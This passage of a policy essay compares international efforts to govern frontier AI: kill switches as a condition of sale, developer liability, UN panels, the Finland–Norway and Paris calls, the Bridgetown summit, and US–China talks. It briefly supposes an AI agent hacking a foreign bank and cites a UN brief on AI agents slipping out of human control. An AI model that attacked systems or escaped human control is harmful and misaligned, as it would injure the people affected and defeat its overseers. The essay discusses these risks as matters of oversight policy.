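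A test is useful only if the government can act on the result. In November an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a laboratory's models in an emergency. She said yes, and that "it has to be a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. Liability complements the switch, which would cover only the systems that Barbados buys. Only the developer or another government could stop an agent attacking from abroad.

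The United States already has something like the switch Mottley wants. When its export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, foreign customers lost access along with everyone else, and the episode deepened European distrust of American dominance, according to Newsday (2026). Richer countries also worry about dependence. Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) quotes a call warning mid-sized economies that countries unable to develop advanced models would have to choose between "dependence and weakness".

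### What exists and what it can do

The main international bodies and declarations on AI have very different supporters, but none of them can stop a training run.

| Body or text | Who supports it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, over American objections | Publish findings |
| Global Dialogue, July 2026 | 163 delegations | Discuss, and publish a summary |
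| Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | Record voluntary aims |
| Finland–Norway call, September 2026 | 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November | Ask the UN to explore a new institution |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders by 23 November | Record promises, with no penalties |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | The hosts, Barbados and the UN | Ask for a framework and a fund |
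| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The two governments | Exchange information |

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel could help governments that have no experts of their own. One of its briefs examined an incident involving AI agents and described a loss of human control as a matter of collective security. But no government has to act on the panel's advice.

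The Delhi summit was the first in its series held in a developing country. Its declaration dealt mainly with spreading AI's benefits, and both the United States and China endorsed it, but Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. A year earlier, 58 countries, including China and India, had signed a declaration at a summit in Paris, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on governance and ignored national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*.

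Finland and Norway launched the most ambitious of the current proposals on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, and asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The agency's inspectors work under agreements that oblige states to admit them, but the call creates no such obligation.

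The call's first 22 signatories came from the European Commission and from 20 countries that together have about 6% of the world's population. Kenya and South Africa were the only African countries among them, and none were from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia. The United States, China, Britain and France were also missing (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). By 20 November the UN counted 32 signatory states.

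Both governments and companies signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call of 9 November. The developers who signed promised to publish known risks, admit independent evaluators and build ways to shut their models down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. The hacked bank in Mottley's example would need that clarity. Published counts differ because signatories kept joining. The UN reported 17 states and 10 developers on 20 November, and Macron gave 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders three days later.

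The French communiqué set no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026), and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before they can sell in a market. That could work for the European Union, which has 450 million customers, but Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, would need many other countries to make the same demand.

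Guterres and Mottley held their own summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. They called on governments to develop, within a year, a shared framework for managing AI risk. Gill had said beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, but that it would not be a treaty or regulation. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

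Berliner Zeitung reports that the proposed Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building seeks about $3 billion in initial funding and that the summit's declaration names no donors. Divided equally among the 134 developing countries of the G77, that would be about $22 million each, which could pay for a small testing centre but not for a share in developing advanced AI. The ozone fund attracted money partly because rich countries needed China and India to join the treaty, and the AI fund's supporters have not yet found similar leverage.

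China has made developing countries a broader offer. It sponsored one of the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions, on building AI capacity, and in July 2025 its premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. That month, leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, said the UN should be at the centre of global AI governance. Many poorer governments would gain from cheap models and training, but a body that one of the two leading AI powers founded and hosted would do little to reduce their dependence on those powers.

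### Objections to universal agreement

International consensus takes a long time to reach. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit they extended the talks to 2028. Nearly two years passed between the advisory body's report and the first Global Dialogue, and the second won't be held until May 2027. Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing their existing laws and making developers liable.

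He is probably right about the speed. But enforcement by Europe and America would leave everyone else depending on their decisions, and it wouldn't cover Chinese developers outside the European and American markets. Governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate at the UN, so although his argument is a good reason not to wait for the UN, it doesn't justify bypassing it.

The countries of the Global South also disagree among themselves. The United Arab Emirates belongs to the G77 and is building a huge data centre complex with American companies, while Barbados wants protection from those companies' products. India wants to share its own AI tools. Brazil, India and Kenya were guests at the G7 summit in June 2026 and took part in some of its discussions, according to the Associated Press (2026). Countries that expect such invitations have less reason to insist on a forum that includes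 every country.

A more serious worry is that governments will accept benefits in exchange for silence about risk. EJIL: Talk! found that access to AI was the recurring theme of the statements at the July Dialogue, which contained very little about a forum to keep AI from threatening peace and security. Governments could make this trade without anyone bribing them. Suppose that strict oversight of dangerous AI would be worth $10 billion to each of 100 countries, and that each country insisting on it would raise the chance of getting it by half a percentage point. Insisting would then be worth only $50 million to a single country, which would do better to accept cheap chips worth $100 million and drop the demand. If all 100 did this, each would give up a 50% chance of a $10 billion benefit.

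The remedy is for developing countries to bargain together, as the G77 does on other subjects. Governments can also ask for benefits and safeguards in the same agreement, so that nobody has to choose between them. The Finland–Norway call partly does this by asking for both stronger oversight and wider access. Developing countries also have good reason to care about more than extinction, since a government whose citizens die of treatable diseases has a strong case for wanting better medicine soon.

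The governments making these claims don't always speak for their people. The July statement by the G77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, while the civil society groups had asked for development based on rights. Nobody elected those groups either, but the difference shows that giving a government a seat may not give its critics a voice. The claim to benefits has a similar weakness, because a payment to a government may never reach the miners or data workers whose contribution justified it. Donors could pay universities, clinics and regional testing centres directly, though governments would object to foreigners bypassing them.

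### Whether two states could settle matters for the rest

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI without the rest of the world. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In the same month, Trump told the UN that people were vastly exaggerating the dangers of AI. He has called the risks a "hoax", yet he agreed to discuss them with the one government that could match American AI. He seems to object mostly to rules that other countries help to make.

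The two countries have most of the world's AI computing power, so a verifiable halt agreed between them might remove most of the danger within months. Someone who puts outcomes first has little reason to wait for the other 191 UN members to agree. Even someone who puts consent first should hesitate to wait, since nobody outside the two countries agreed to the race either.

A lasting halt, however, would need other countries' cooperation. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, so the United States and China don't control the whole supply. Training a model of a given ability also gets cheaper every year. Governments that had no part in making a halt, and couldn't break it in 2027, might be able to by 2035.

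On matters other than survival, the two powers could act in their own interests, for instance by dividing the world's markets, deciding which countries may buy the best models, or agreeing not to criticise each other's surveillance. Other countries would then live under a settlement imposed on them, even if both governments had some authority at home.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a useful precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote it largely between themselves and presented identical drafts in August 1967. Other countries, notably Mexico, then pressed for stronger commitments on disarmament and civilian nuclear power. The final text included both because the treaty could not work without those countries' signatures.

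An AI treaty could follow the same order. The two leading powers would first agree on how to prevent a catastrophe, and the General Assembly would then debate the terms and propose changes. But a halt in the next few years wouldn't need the signature of Belize or the Congo, which couldn't build a frontier model. The countries with influence would be those that make chips, host large data centres or have hundreds of millions of customers, such as the Netherlands, the Emirates and India. Smaller countries would have to rely on these governments, or on the two powers' wish to look legitimate. A fixed expiry date would improve their position, because more of them might be able to break the treaty by the time it came up for renewal.
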